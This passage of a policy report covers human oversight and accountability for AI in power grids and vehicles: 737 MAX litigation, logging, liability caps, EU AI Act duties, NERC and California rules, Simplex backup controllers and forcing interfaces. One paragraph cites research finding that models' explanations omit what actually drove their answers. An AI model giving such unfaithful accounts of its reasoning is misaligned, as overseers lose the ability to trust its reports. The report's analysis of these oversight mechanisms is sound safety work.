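| November 2025 | A judge dismisses the charge at the department's request |
| 31 March 2026 | The appeals court rejects the families' challenge |
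| May 2026 | The same court refuses to rehear the case |

The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, wrote that the 2025 deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but held that disagreeing with the government was not enough reason to block it. The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The appeals court found that the Justice Department had consulted the families about this deal and had not misled them. It held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review whether dropping the charge served the public interest. In May it refused a rehearing (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), and no court has tried the charge against Boeing.

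In the criminal case, prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing employees. No FAA official faced charges, though Congress tightened the approval rules in December 2020.

Compensation for deaths in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes has taken years. Payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates were about to begin in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. The average is about $1.3 million for each person killed. Some families also sued, and a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Boeing may not bear the whole cost of the second crash, since it is in arbitration over insurance coverage,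 according to Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row*.

The 737 MAX case does not fit well with the idea that unpredictable machines cause the responsibility gap. Engineers could read every rule in MCAS, yet no individual has been convicted over the crashes. Many people had each made part of the decision, and prosecutors chose to settle with the company. An AI system would add unpredictability to those difficulties. The appeals court's summary also shows a trace of the moral crumple zone, because it attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes, although the pilots were unfamiliar with MCAS because Boeing had not told them about it.

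### What a record must contain

Nobody can assign blame fairly without knowing what happened. The Tempe investigators could follow the software's classifications almost second by second because the car had recorded them. The behaviour of an AI agent in a control room is harder to reconstruct. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that it depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model, and that the model may give different answers to the same input. A useful log therefore has to contain much more than the final command.

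| Record | What it lets an investigator determine |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings | Which system acted, and whether an update had changed it |
| Every reading and document the agent received, with times | Whether it had the old map or misread a correct one |
| Each tool it used and the result | Whether it tested the plan in a simulator |
| Its permissions and safety limits at that moment | Whether it did something its owner had forbidden |
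| What the operator saw, for how long, and what the operator did | Whether the approval was a real check |
| The command sent and the equipment's response | Whether the fault lay in the plan or in the breaker |

In the hypothetical blackout, the second row would distinguish a failure by the maintenance department from one by the agent. The fifth would show that the operator had 30 seconds and no warning about the map, which would give the operator good protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

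The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Those models are old, but the result is a reason to record what an agent read and did as well as its explanation. Investigators can also run the same model again with the correct map and see whether the plan changes. They need many runs because the model's answers vary, and they can't do any if the supplier has retired that version.

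Few utilities seem ready for this. In an October 2026 article, Wilden warned that most of them could not retrace an AI system's decisions, but this is one expert's view rather than a survey finding, so it cannot establish how many could not. Other industries report similar trouble. Sandle (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI creates a new enterprise risk* that when several agents work together, noticing a failure is easier than working out which agent caused it.

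Limited storage is a poor excuse for not keeping a record of what an AI system read. If a system sorts 10,000 security alerts a day and reads 20 kilobytes of text for each, a complete copy of its inputs takes 200 megabytes a day, or about 73 gigabytes a year. An ordinary laptop could hold several years of that. Video and fast sensor data would take far more space, but access to the records is probably the bigger obstacle. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. Piernot's examples are hiring, credit and customer complaints, but a utility that rents a model from a supplier is in much the same position.

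### Contracts and suppliers' limits on liability

Software contracts often limit what a supplier owes to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and commonly exclude indirect losses such as lost business. In the invented case, the supplier charges $400,000 a year. Even if its agent were entirely at fault, the utility would recover at most 0.8 percent of the $50 million loss.

Such a cap weakens the supplier's reason to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a $50,000 improvement to this utility's system would remove a 1 in 100 chance of the blackout. The improvement would save an expected $500,000 overall but reduce the supplier's expected liability by only $4,000. The supplier might still make it to protect its reputation.

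But suppliers have a serious argument for caps on liability. A supplier that sells the same agent to 1,000 utilities could face claims of $50 billion if a shared fault struck them all on one day. No insurer would readily cover that, and a small company would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. The utility also knows its own grid and decides how much authority the agent gets, so it can often limit the damage more cheaply than the supplier.

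After the CrowdStrike crash, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which is a much more serious failing than ordinary carelessness. Courts often refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence, but proving it requires evidence of what the supplier knew and did, which the supplier usually holds.

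A contract between a utility and its supplier does not bind people injured by a failure. The European Union's revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim from the manufacturer for death, injury or damage to their property, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Only individuals can claim under it, so the utility would still have to rely on its contract for its own losses. A utility that cannot negotiate a higher liability cap may still be able to get access to the agent's records, which would cost the supplier far less.

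## What do laws and regulators require of human oversight?

Few rules now in force require a person to supervise AI in critical infrastructure, and even fewer require anyone to check whether that person could catch a mistake. The European Union has the most detailed requirements, but they will not apply to power grids until December 2027. American electricity rules require control-room staff to be tested but hardly mention the software they use. California sets time limits for driverless-car companies to respond to emergency services, and a regulator can easily measure whether the companies meet those limits.

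A rule can require human oversight without requiring that the oversight be effective. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. At a minimum, a person has to be able to take over when the AI fails. It is harder to notice the AI's errors while it is running, and harder still to correct them without also overruling the AI when it is right.

### Which AI systems in infrastructure count as high-risk?

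The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure such as cloud computing centres, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes them as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

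The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and narrowed the term. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The supplier decides the intended purpose, so it has a reason to describe its product as an efficiency tool. The clause about dangerous failures limits this, but applying it takes judgment. The fire alarm is the only official example in the table, and it comes from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. The other entries are unofficial interpretations of the text.

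| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Disconnects customers to stop a grid collapse | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent a dangerous failure |
| Filters alarms in a control room | Unclear | The supplier may call it user assistance, but a lost alarm could endanger people |
| Forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity | Probably not | It serves efficiency, and staff can usually correct a bad forecast in time |
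| Sorts security alerts at a utility | Probably not | It serves only cybersecurity |

The last row shows a significant gap, because an AI that closes thousands of security alerts a day without anyone seeing them might not be subject to the oversight duties. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, says the Commission's draft guidelines leave only a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk class.

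Cars, trains and aircraft are also mostly exempt from these duties because they have their own safety laws, which are supposed to adopt equivalent requirements later. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

### What the supplier and the user must do

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. The system must enable its supervisors to:

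- understand its abilities and limits, and detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Human oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but a person does not have to approve each action. A fast automatic controller could therefore comply with a human "on the loop", who monitors it and can intervene.

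Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The company must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

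Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias beforehand did not help people notice problems that the aid had missed. The stop button is also limited, because there may be no safe state to stop in. A stationary robotaxi is fairly safe for its passengers but can block a fire engine. Switching off a load-shedding controller halfway through an emergency could cause the collapse it was meant to prevent.

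The most concrete check in Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it. This rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but does not cover infrastructure.

### When the European duties start, and who checks them

None of these duties applies to grid operators yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

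A supplier that lawfully sells or installs even one unit of a product before the duties start can keep selling that product without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This could give suppliers a reason not to improve old products. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Suppliers of AI agents may benefit less from the exemption because they replace the underlying models so often, but regulators would have to decide whether a new model is a significant change.

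Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of AI systems for infrastructure assess their own compliance. Of the other uses the Act lists alongside infrastructure, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A supplier that follows official European standards can presume that it complies with the AI Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). When the timeline was last updated, in October 2026, they had finished one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so suppliers still had no official method for showing that people can supervise their products.

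### Voluntary advice on AI in industrial equipment

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, and their advice is voluntary, so nobody checks compliance.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds or separate sensor readings to trigger human intervention.

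The advice on language models is a year old, and models have improved greatly since then. The agencies published no error rates to support it, so it is hard to know how much models would have to improve for the agencies to change it. The advice on active control should stay relevant for longer. It leaves AI little role in the fastest responses, but fixed-rule equipment already handles those.

CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend teaching staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or a machine's vibration. They add that keeping people in the loop keeps them trained, but this seems true only if operators have to diagnose the problem themselves before they approve a response.

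### American rules for the people who run the grid

Binding American rules focus on the operators. NERC's reliability standards require the organisations that run the high-voltage network to staff their real-time desks with certified people, who must pass an exam and then maintain their certification through continuing training.

Another NERC standard requires a company that operates transmission lines to act to keep its area reliable, or to instruct others to act. Those instructed must comply unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. These standards have been in force for years. NERC and its regional partners audit the companies, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day.

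NERC's training standard comes closest to testing whether people could take over from software. Companies must verify that operators can perform the real-time tasks that affect reliability, and many must also train them for emergencies on simulators. But companies only have to check an operator on each task once, unless the task changes. An operator could pass, then leave the task to software for ten years without being checked again. Installing the software might count as a change that requires a new check, and it would be useful to read the standard that way.

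NERC wrote these standards before AI agents existed. They require a certified person at the desk but do not require that person to be able to understand or stop an AI system there. The main actions that NERC and the federal energy regulator took on AI in 2026 concerned data centres as customers of the grid. Neither body appears to have issued a binding rule on AI in control rooms.

New York's Public Service Commission is still finding out which AI systems its utilities use. On 17 September 2026 it ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, Utility Dive reports. The utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, and the commission will compare these with accepted frameworks for managing AI. Its reasons for the order included cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

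The order covers software that makes predictions or recommendations as well as decisions, so it should include many advisory tools that the European definition leaves out. It does not require anyone to supervise those tools, but an inventory is a sensible start because a regulator cannot test the oversight of systems it does not know about.

### Emergency response for driverless cars in California

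California's rules for driverless-car companies are binding and in force. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, while the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. A company must maintain a communication link between its cars and trained remote staff, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars.

A 2024 state law added duties that took effect in July 2026. Companies must run a dedicated phone line for emergency services and fit each car with a device that lets a firefighter talk to remote staff. If officials declare an area off limits, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The DMV's 2026 regulations also give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency officials. Some officials waited far longer on Waymo's hotline during San Francisco's power cut.

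These limits address a known failure, and officials can use call records to check compliance. But while the company must instruct its cars to leave within two minutes, the cars do not have to be gone by then, and a stalled car may be unable to leave. The rules also appear to set no minimum number of remote staff per car.

The passenger rules depend more on documents. A company must file a plan that describes, among other things, how it will respond to unsafe situations and help passengers who call. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the agency's staff approved Waymo's updated plan in August, after asking for more information about major disruptions. In response, Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders.

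Citing the San Francisco power cut, San Diego's transit agency objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff rejected the objection because road safety is the DMV's job and they were reviewing only whether the plan met the requirements. That division of work is lawful and fairly logical, but a written plan is poor evidence of how a company will cope when hundreds of cars need help at once. The DMV can respond to actual performance, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November, but only after something has gone wrong.

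### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that most people cannot do the supervising these policies expect. The policies can do harm, because a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility away from the officials who chose it. Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

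The experiments on automation bias support the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to establish because it depends on whether officials would have rejected the algorithm if nobody had promised to supervise it. Green also studied government decisions about people, such as those in courts, where humans can usually still do the work without the algorithm. Humans cannot take over in this way when a grid fault spreads within a second.

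Gaube and colleagues share part of Green's concern. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

General promises of human control are especially open to Green's objection. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to pursue this proposal during its 2027 presidency of the G20, but it is not binding. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds American forces, but its requirement of "appropriate" human judgment leaves a great deal open to interpretation.

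Oversight rules can still help if they require changes to the system as well as a supervisor. A duty to give supervisors authority makes it harder to punish an operator who stops the software and turns out to be wrong. Design duties also affect engineers' decisions before an emergency. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Uber's software delayed braking for a second without alerting the driver. Article 14 would not have covered either vehicle, but a similar duty to disclose a system's limits and faults would have made both decisions hard to defend.

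Green's criticism therefore seems right about rules that only put a person at the end of the process, but too harsh on rules that also give that person information and power. Article 14 has elements of both kinds of rule. Its main omission is a minimum time for a supervisor to check a recommendation. A utility that allows 30 seconds could still argue that it has appointed a competent person with full authority to refuse.

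### Which rules test whether oversight works?

A position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well people supervise AI systems. Most current rules are closer to checklists.

| Rule | What an inspector could examine | What it would show about the people |
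|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Design documents, staff training and the means of stopping the system | Whether they have the tools and authority to intervene |
| Joint guidance | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Nothing |
| NERC standards | Exam results, task checks and simulator training | Whether they can run the grid |
| New York's order | Lists of AI systems and written policies | Very little so far |
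| California's response times | Call records and instructions to the fleet | Whether they respond quickly |
| California's passenger safety plans | Written procedures | Whether the company has planned for them to respond |

Only NERC's standards and California's time limits test human performance directly, and neither tests whether a person would notice an AI's wrong recommendation. A simulator test of this could take less than seven hours, with an operator spending two minutes on each of 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. If the operator caught 18 of the errors, a regulator could be 95 percent confident that the operator's true detection rate was above about 72 percent. This estimate is imprecise, but it easily distinguishes a careful supervisor from one who approves everything.

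The result would probably overstate how well the operator catches errors. A good system should make far fewer than one error in ten, and people check an unreliable machine more closely. A more realistic test would spread the planted errors over months of ordinary work. The regulator would also have to count how many correct recommendations the operator rejected.

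## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported safeguards are hard limits on what software can do and simple, well-tested controllers that take over before the software reaches those limits. They suit narrow jobs, such as keeping a voltage within range, better than open-ended ones, such as restoring power to a country. Having people give their own judgement before they see the machine's advice reduces blind agreement, but may also make them reject more good advice. The evidence for drills and spare staff comes more from accidents than from experiments, and both are easy to cut because in most years they aren't needed.

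### Limits that the software cannot exceed

A hard limit is a rule outside the AI that blocks certain commands, regardless of why the AI sent them. A utility might let an agent disconnect at most 200 megawatts of demand in ten minutes, or block any command that would cut a town's last power supply. Such limits are cheap and can protect against a confident wrong action even when nobody foresaw the mistake. Boeing added hard limits to the 737 MAX after the crashes. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

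A limit needs trustworthy data to work. In the hypothetical blackout that began with a week-old network map, a rule protecting the town's last supply would also have failed if it had used that map, so the rule would need live breaker positions.

Limits also block correct actions. In Ohio in 2003, disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts could have prevented the wider blackout, but a 200-megawatt cap would have stopped an agent from doing it. Somebody therefore needs the authority and enough time to lift the limit.

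Momentum matters as well. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A car at speed v and distance d from the wall, with maximum braking a, can still stop only if

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

A car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop before a wall 30 metres away only if it is travelling at no more than about 20 metres per second. A good limit therefore keeps the system in states it can still recover from, which is stricter than keeping it out of states that are already harmful.

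### How a simple controller takes over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. A decision module chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

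*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested this safeguard on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own power sources. A neural network controlled the solar panels' output voltage, which had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The backup was a standard formula that adjusts the voltage in proportion to a power imbalance.

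The researchers first derived a function h of the grid's state x. Wherever h is positive, the backup can provably keep the voltage within the limit. The system then repeated these steps every 3.2 milliseconds:

1. The neural network proposes an action u.
2. The decision module predicts the value of h one period later, ĥ(x, u), and subtracts λ, the largest error that the prediction could contain.
3. If ĥ(x, u) − λ is above zero, and the measurements are far enough inside the range that the proof covers, the action goes ahead.
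4. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. The neural network gets control back once h is likely to stay positive for several more periods.

If the backup can rescue the system now, and the module allows only actions that preserve this ability, the backup can always rescue the system.

In the simplest layout, the neural network settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds on average and the backup in 102.3, so using the backup all the time would have been slower. The backup never took over in 100 ordinary runs. When the researchers substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage, the system switched to the backup about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have reached the limit. They also searched 100,000 starting states in each of three layouts for inputs that would make the network fail, and found 19 in total. All 19 caused a violation when the network acted alone, but none did with the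 backup in place.

Simplex also eases the problem of retesting AI after every update. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof concerns the backup, so engineers do not have to repeat it when they replace the main controller. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller.

The best field evidence is the rescue record of Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that pulls the aircraft up to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues class it as the same kind of safeguard, treating the pilot as the controller that nobody can verify.

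### What Simplex cannot guarantee

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the equipment, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs enough from the model. Damare and colleagues' model matched a detailed simulator to within about 0.2%, but nobody has a model that accurate for a national grid with a million rooftop solar panels.

Engineers can also usually prove safety for only part of the region that is actually safe, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026) reduced this problem on mobile robots by choosing among several backups. Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so the main burden is likely to be engineers' time rather than computing. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues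 (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025) ran tests on a pendulum and a small rover, and warn that repeatedly switching between controllers can itself cause instability.

The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a national grid can do neither. The backup need not match everything the AI does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes, but it must keep the system safe or make it safe again. When there are many controllers, engineers must also show that the controllers interact safely, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) calls a substantially harder problem. The data centres in Virginia, for example, each had a sensible backup but caused trouble by using their backups at the same time.

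An AI agent that writes switching plans needs a different kind of check. *GURU* (2026) describes a system in which learned agents propose actions, a validated calculation tests them, and a set of rules determines whether they go ahead. On a grid, the calculation could reject any plan that overloads a line, but it finds only the problems it is designed to detect. A check for overloads alone might well have passed the line reconnections that raised the voltage in Spain.

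### Backups that share neither code nor data

The backups at NATS and FirstEnergy failed because they ran the same software on the same input as the primary systems. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is that identical copies have the same faults, and the established defence is to use different designs. The Boeing 777 has three makes of processor and two flight controllers, one based on the older 747, according to slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Canadian rules require nuclear plants to separate safety systems completely from control systems, as *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* explains.

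Separate teams can still make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. But even an imperfect second design helps a lot. If the backup fails in only a tenth of the cases where the primary system fails, joint failures are ten times rarer than with two identical copies.

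Writing and maintaining a second design is expensive. A utility that installs AI can save money by keeping its old rule-based software as the fallback, which is one of the options CISA and its partners recommend. Someone still has to update the old software's settings and remember how it works.

### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, a new system receives live data and records what it would do, but cannot act. Engineers compare its choices with the operators'. This exposes bad data connections and routine mistakes without endangering anyone.

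The main drawback of a silent trial is the time it takes. In a control room that handles 200 faults a year, the AI would have to run for about 18 months without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is below 1 percent. By then the supplier may have replaced the model. A silent trial also can't show what would have happened if operators had followed different advice, or whether they would have noticed that the advice was wrong. CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in live operation.

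Staged release works very well against faults that appear quickly, like CrowdStrike's, and poorly against rare ones. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 substation-days. A trial at ten substations for 30 days has only a 26 percent chance of encountering it:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Operators need to return to the old version after a bad release, but this can be difficult if a crash has cut off the connection or the supplier runs the model in its own cloud. CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers whether their products work without a continuous connection, and letting operators switch off AI features themselves. They also recommend setting performance thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, so that people don't have to debate the decision during an emergency.

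### Asking for a judgement first

Some interfaces hold back the AI's answer until the user gives their own, asks for help or waits a while. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which members of the public had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates on a plate and choose a replacement. The table covers the first part of the task.

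| Result | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing interfaces helped people on questions the AI got wrong and did no measurable harm overall. But people who used them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Users also rated the forcing interfaces as more complex than plain explanations. The participants who most enjoy difficult thinking gained more on the full task, and liked the forcing interfaces less than the explanations.

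People often seem to dislike cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. These designs also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing interfaces failed to reduce bias from the AI's advice.

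Professionals may react differently from the public. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings immediately, and eight had to record their own first. On the clearest kinds of finding, the results were:

| AI's advice | Accuracy when radiologists saw it immediately | Accuracy when they judged first |
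|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. The study was small, and the four-point difference could be chance. If both differences are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings. At that rate, judging first is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does at least roughly eight times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could easily be true of a grid command that might black out a city.

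Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. The average was 189 seconds per image, compared with 191 without this step. But they rated the AI as less useful, and changed their first answer in only 5 percent of the cases where it disagreed with the AI. Some may have stopped considering the AI's advice.

A control room could require operators to record their own judgement before seeing an AI's plan, but only for slow, consequential decisions. Before seeing a restoration plan, for example, an operator might have to name the area to energise first and the main danger. Doing this for each of 50 switching steps would delay restoration and probably lead to careless answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting people review related steps as one batch.

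Making the AI's recommendations easier to check may help more than adding friction. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Showing a contradictory voltage reading next to the recommendation might therefore be more useful than showing a page of the AI's reasoning.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating staff and making sure reviewers do not benefit from approving the AI's work. They acknowledge that planting errors to monitor reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. These are proposals, and no trials have measured their effect.

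### Practice, drills and spare staff

Regular manual work is the obvious remedy for fading skills, and the pilots who had flown more recently performed better. It need not take much time. If each of 20 operators works manually for two hours a month, the total is 480 hours a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. The more serious drawback is the risk of a mistake on a live grid, which operators can reduce by practising when the grid is calm, with hard limits active in the background.

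Drills should include unannounced failures. For example, an instructor could stop the alarms and have a colleague phone from a "neighbouring utility" to report a problem. FirstEnergy's operators faced this situation in 2003. Casner's test of pilots suggested that the faults also have to vary.

A black-start test checks whether a power station can start without outside electricity and supply a small isolated area. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended realistic tests at least every three years, along with joint exercises for grid operators, local distributors and major power plants. According to Power Magazine's summary, it did so because some stations had trouble starting, solar plants that nobody could control disrupted the isolated areas, and phone systems at distributors and power plants failed. A simulator would probably have missed the phone failures. The panel also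 wants 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks.

Spare staff are more expensive. In the earlier queueing example, a surge in requests from driverless cars increased the number of remote workers needed from 9 to 36. Keeping 27 extra people on duty around the clock takes about 130 employees. At an assumed $80,000 each, they would cost roughly $10 million a year, and they would usually have little to do. Staff on call would cost much less, and they might have been enough in San Francisco, where requests surged hours into the power cut.

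### Sorting five grid actions

No single set of safeguards suits every action. The table sorts five actions by the time available, whether operators can undo them, and the harm if they are wrong. The times and quantities are assumptions for an imaginary grid.

| Action | Time available | Can operators undo it? | Harm if wrong | Oversight | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip a faulty line | 0.1 seconds | Yes, within seconds | Small; the grid can lose one line | Human out of the loop | A second relay of a different make |
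| Switch a reactor | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Yes, within a minute | Small; voltage shifts by a few kilovolts | Human on the loop | Fixed voltage thresholds, then manual switching |
| Shed load | 1 second if frequency is collapsing; 15 minutes if a line is slowly overheating | Partly; power returns within an hour | Serious; 100,000 customers lose power | Out of the loop in the fast case, in the loop in the slow one | Fixed frequency relays; a printed list of districts |
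| Re-energise a region | Hours | No; a failed attempt costs two hours | Severe; a second collapse or damaged equipment | Human in the loop | A rehearsed plan and independent phones |
| Isolate a control network under cyberattack | 1 to 10 minutes | Slowly; reconnection takes half a day | Severe; staff lose sight of 40 substations | Divided, as explained below | Local relays, and crews at the substations |

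Sharma and Pursiainen likewise recommend human approval for restoring service. None of the fast automatic actions needs AI. A learned model or agent would be most useful for dealing with the overheating line and restoring service, where it could compare plans and leave the decision to an operator.

The criteria conflict in a cyberattack. The short time available favours automatic isolation, while the potential harm favours waiting for a person. Suppose a false isolation costs $2 million, and waiting five minutes for an analyst lets a real attack do an extra $10 million of damage. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, automatic isolation is better when

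p × 10 > (1 − p) × 2, so p > 17%

Only about 9 percent of alarms from the detector described earlier were real, so waiting is better than responding immediately. An attacker could also fake an attack to make the utility cut itself off.

Automating only part of the response resolves much of the conflict. Suppose that blocking only outside suppliers' remote access costs $20,000 if the alarm is false and prevents $5 million of damage if it is real. Automating that step makes sense whenever the probability that the alarm is real is above 0.4 percent. The software can therefore block remote access immediately while an analyst decides on the rest of the response. This assumes that the analyst usually decides correctly and that the attack is coming through the suppliers' remote access, and either assumption may be wrong.

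### Is fallback capacity worth paying for?

A utility can always save money this year by cancelling a drill, and usually nothing bad happens. To test whether the saving makes sense, suppose a large grid operator spends $10 million a year on fallback capacity:

| Assumed yearly expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five days of drills for 500 people, at $1,000 a day | $2.5 million |
| Simulator and instructors | $3 million |
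| Four black-start tests, at $1 million each | $4 million |
| Backup communications | $0.5 million |

For the loss, there is a real figure from 2003. The US-Canada task force put the cost of that blackout in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Let L be the loss from one blackout, f the share of it that preparation prevents and C the yearly cost. Preparation pays for itself if the yearly probability of a blackout is above

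p = C / (f × L)

The table gives this break-even point for different values of f, which are also assumptions.

| Share of the loss prevented | If a blackout costs $4 billion | If a blackout costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 8 years | 1 in 20 years |
| 10% | 1 in 40 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 25% | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 250 years |

Whether preparation is worth its cost depends on how often blackouts happen. If preparation prevents a tenth of a $4 billion loss, it saves an expected $40 million a year when blackouts happen once a decade, but only $4 million a year when they happen once a century.

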